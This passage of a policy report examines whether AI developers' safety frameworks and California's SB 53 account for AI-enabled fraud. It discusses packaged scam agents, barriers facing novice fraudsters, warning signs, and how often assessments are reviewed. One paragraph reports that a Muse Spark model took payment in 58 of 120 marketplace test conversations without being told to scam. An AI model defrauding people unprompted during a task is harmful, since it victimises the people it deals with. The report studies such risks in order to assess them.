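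On 9 July, 36 days later, Meta released the next model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools and scaffolds. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the company could no longer rule out "high" cybersecurity risk before safeguards were applied. The success rate on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 65% to 93%. The June judgement may have been correct when Meta made it, but it was of little use for assessing the model the company was selling in July.

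These ratings are based mostly on hacking. In April, Muse Spark scored 57.3 on a test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), while three open-weight models scored between 41.2 and 54.0. The deployed system refused 99.9% of requests for help with such manipulation. Yet a Muse Spark model took payment in 58 of 120 conversations in Squire's marketplace test, where the instructions never mentioned a scam. In the July report, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1 on social engineering, evidently on a different scale, so the two reports don't show whether the ability improved.

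### Whether company frameworks and laws track fraud

Among the three developers compared below, only Meta names fraud as an outcome to prevent. Its 2025 framework described a model that automated whole scams for much less than criminal services charged. The flaw in that comparison was that if criminals began to sell cheap AI-run scams, a new model would no longer be much cheaper than the market, and so would not count as a new danger.

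The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* compares the cost with what would be possible without advanced AI. It also covers scams in which AI automates only some steps, such as targeting, messaging or moving money. Meta's staff and outside experts look for the largest bottlenecks in current scams, then test whether a model could remove them. The framework gives numerical thresholds for hacking but none for fraud.

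Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no fraud category, though large-scale fraud might fall under its category for harmful manipulation. *California SB 53* (2025) mentions "theft by false pretense" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only for a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

| Document | Misuse risks it tracks | Treatment of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, second framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | One of three cybersecurity outcomes |
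| OpenAI, governance framework | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; harmful manipulation | No category; theft by a model acting on its own counts as loss of control |
| Google | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; harmful manipulation | No category |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; serious crimes by unsupervised models | Only without meaningful human oversight, and only above a very high level of harm |

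For fraud, the California law's harm threshold is more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident. At $10,000 per victim, that would take over 100,000 victims. If 5,000 people bought the same packaged scam agent and each stole $30,000, they would take $150 million in total, but a court might well treat the thefts as 5,000 separate incidents. Most of the buyers would also choose targets or handle the money themselves, which could count as human oversight. The law therefore probably doesn't cover the harm that would follow if fraud became easy for ordinary users.

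OpenAI used to test a related ability, persuasion. It stopped specifically evaluating this in April 2025, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company now considers monitoring after release a better protection against harmful manipulation than testing beforehand. It has closed several scam networks, so it does look for fraud. But because the frameworks have no fraud category, they do not require a company to delay releasing a model that is good at running scams.

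### One builder and thousands of buyers

The argument's main weakness is that it usually considers the skill needed to build an agent, when most criminals would only need the skill to buy one. One specialist can package a workflow for thousands of customers. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect for 100,000 people who want to try fraud in a given year.

| What is on sale (invented) | Buyers who succeed | Others who succeed | Total |
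|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 100 of 100,000 (0.1%) | 100 |
| A service that holds the conversations | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 90 of 90,000 (0.1%) | 590 |
| A service that also receives the payments | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 90 of 90,000 (0.1%) | 2,090 |

In all three rows, a person who tries to build an agent alone has a 0.1% chance of success. Researchers who tested only that would report no change, even though the number of successful fraudsters rose 20-fold.

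The typical specialist's behaviour also matters little, because one seller is enough to supply ordinary users. If 2,000 people could build such a service and each had a 0.1% chance of selling it in a given year, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did. At $50 a month, the price of WormGPT 4, 10,000 subscribers would pay $6 million a year. Most criminal AI products have had far fewer customers, but the Telegram bot for romance scammers had more than 10,000 monthly users.

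A legitimate company can also do the packaging. In early 2026, as Hughes and colleagues recount, people used the image generator on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people, which a forum group had once been able to charge for. X's users could do this without becoming more skilled because a company had given them a permissive tool.

Skilled techniques have also spread quickly in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a method that a suspected state-sponsored group used to run largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and free software reproduced much of the tooling. The attackers Anthropic catches are not a random sample.

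### How much a lower barrier would change

One objection is that a lack of skill never kept people out of fraud, so making fraud easier will change little. The forum evidence supports this, since beginners could already buy scripts and complete methods, and so does the shortage of money mules that Florêncio and Herley described. But if the objection is right, it undermines the difficulty argument, because difficulty was not protecting anyone. Assessors would then do better to rely on the shortage of accounts and mules, and to measure it. The objection is also weaker for conversation than for coding, because an agent removes the limit on how many people a lone fraudster can talk to.

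A second, strong objection is that difficulty can slow the growth of a crime even if it never stops a determined person. Suppose 100,000 people are curious about running a scam agent, and half of those remaining give up at each of five obstacles. About 3,100 would finish. If two of the obstacles were removed, 12,500 would finish. Difficulty still reduces fraud in this example, but by less as each obstacle disappears. An assessment should therefore estimate how many people a given obstacle stops, instead of treating the task as either possible or impossible.

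The third objection is that skilled groups will do more harm than novices. Cryptocurrency scams that had paid sellers of AI tools took a median of $4,838 a day, according to Chainalysis, or about $1.8 million over a full year. If 500 novices stole $5,000 each, they would take $2.5 million, less than two such scams would take in a year. An assessor could therefore be right about novices and still miss most of the harm. Novices also matter, partly because police can arrest the leaders of one organisation, but 500 unconnected offenders would need 500 investigations.

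The second objection is a good reason to consider difficulty in an assessment, but not to rely on it alone. As the third objection suggests, difficulty for ordinary users doesn't account for people who already find the work easy.

### Signs that the argument has expired

Assessors could decide in advance what evidence would make them give up the argument. The thresholds below are judgements, and reasonable people would choose different numbers. Setting them early matters more than the exact values, because it stops assessors from explaining away each new piece of evidence.

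| Sign | Threshold | Source of data | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice completion rate | 10% of ordinary users with a ready-made agent finish a week-long simulated task, at least twice the rate without AI | Controlled trials on an honest stand-in for fraud | No trial |
| Time to a first working run | The median ordinary user, working alone, has an agent holding a simulated conversation within two hours | Usability tests, repeated with each major product | Possibly met; vendors claim minutes for ordinary agents |
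| Price of a packaged service | A service that covers conversation, accounts and payment costs under $500 a month and works when tested | Test purchases with invented victims | No complete service documented |
| Resale market | Three sellers who did not build the product resell it for six months | Messaging channels, escrow marketplaces, cryptocurrency payments | None documented for scam agents |
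| Unskilled operators | One in five AI-related fraud cases in a year involves an unskilled person working without an organisation | AI companies' reports, police files | None of the six main cases examined |

Time to a first run will probably be the first of these signs to reach its threshold, but it is the weakest evidence, because starting an agent is much easier than keeping its accounts open. A resale market would be the strongest evidence. Resellers cannot repair a product they did not build, so their customers must be getting it to work without the builder's help.

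A scam service's price is informative only if the service works, so researchers would need to buy these services and test them on invented victims, as Mirian and colleagues did with email hacking services. The $500 limit is half the forecast's $1,000 budget, which leaves the buyer money for other costs.

Estimating the share of unskilled operators would take more cases than anyone has published. Even if the six cases had been a random sample, which they were not, finding no unskilled operators among them would be compatible with a true share of up to 39%. Ruling out a share of one in five would take at least 14 random cases with no unskilled operators. Anthropic also warns that investigators can no longer infer who is behind a hacking operation from how sophisticated it is. They would have to judge an operator's skill from other evidence, such as the questions the person asked.

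Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. A similar database for fraud would help, particularly if police recorded who built the tools in each case and whether the suspect could have built them.

A sensible rule would be to drop the difficulty argument when the resale sign reaches its threshold, or when any two of the other signs do, since a single trial or a handful of cases could be a fluke. It is better to drop the argument too early than too late, because extra testing does less harm than fraud.

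### How often to review the claim

Meta and OpenAI each review their frameworks at least once a year, and OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. These intervals are long given how fast agents improve. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that agents can complete grows about threefold in six months and less than twofold in three months.

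Very frequent reviews can also lead to rushed, lower-quality work. Anthropic's policy used to require evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid this problem, according to Anthropic (2026). The policy has changed more often than that, with four versions between February and May 2026.

Of the five signs, prices and advertisements are much cheaper to check than those that need a trial, so researchers could check the market every three months and run the full set of tests every six. Checking the market only every six months would be too slow, because the shortest packaging lag in the forecast, from a new ability to a paid service, is five months.

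The release of a product that lets people connect a model to tools, such as Meta's in July, should prompt an immediate review. So should a sudden jump in a model's ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of tests on an unreleased model led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Google sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level to warn its staff before a model can cross that level between two assessments. The same approach would work for fraud, with a warning at, say, a 5% completion rate for novices.

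Each claim that a task is too difficult for ordinary users should have an expiry date and a list of conditions that would end it sooner. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions that may undermine its reasons for accepting a risk. It also treats the result of a single test as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because people may later find better scaffolds.

Reviewing safety assessments helps much less with open-weight models, because a company cannot recall a model if it finds that its assessment is out of date. Fraud would have to remain too difficult for ordinary users for as long as criminals found the model useful, which could be several years. Difficulty is therefore a weak argument for releasing a capable open-weight model, even at the time of release.

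### What could replace it

A better way to argue for safety is to identify the step that limits fraud and show that a model does not make it easier. Meta takes this approach when it looks for bottlenecks, and Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating on the tasks where a little extra help would quickly produce more successful attacks. For fraud, researchers could track the price of verified accounts and the cost of receiving a victim's money. If either fell soon after a model's release, that would be a warning. But bottlenecks can disappear. Meta's examples of dangerous abilities include creating tens of thousands of realistic accounts and laundering money with little human help, so a claim about bottlenecks also needs expiry conditions.

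Assessors should also measure how much one skilled operator can do, because skilled groups probably cause most of the losses and a test of novices would miss them. A test could give a specialist an agent and a week, then count how many wary simulated targets the specialist brings to the point of payment, and at what cost.

Developers of closed models could offer evidence about their safeguards, most usefully the share of staged scam networks that their monitoring finds and how many days it takes to find them. Like account bans, quick detection would protect people more from long scams than from short ones.

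Google considers what a model adds to the tools criminals already have, and reasons that a release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but if every developer reasons the same way, each release can look harmless while fraud as a whole becomes easier. Someone outside the companies would need to track the total. Aguirre and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to report how much help their models give, which would make this possible.
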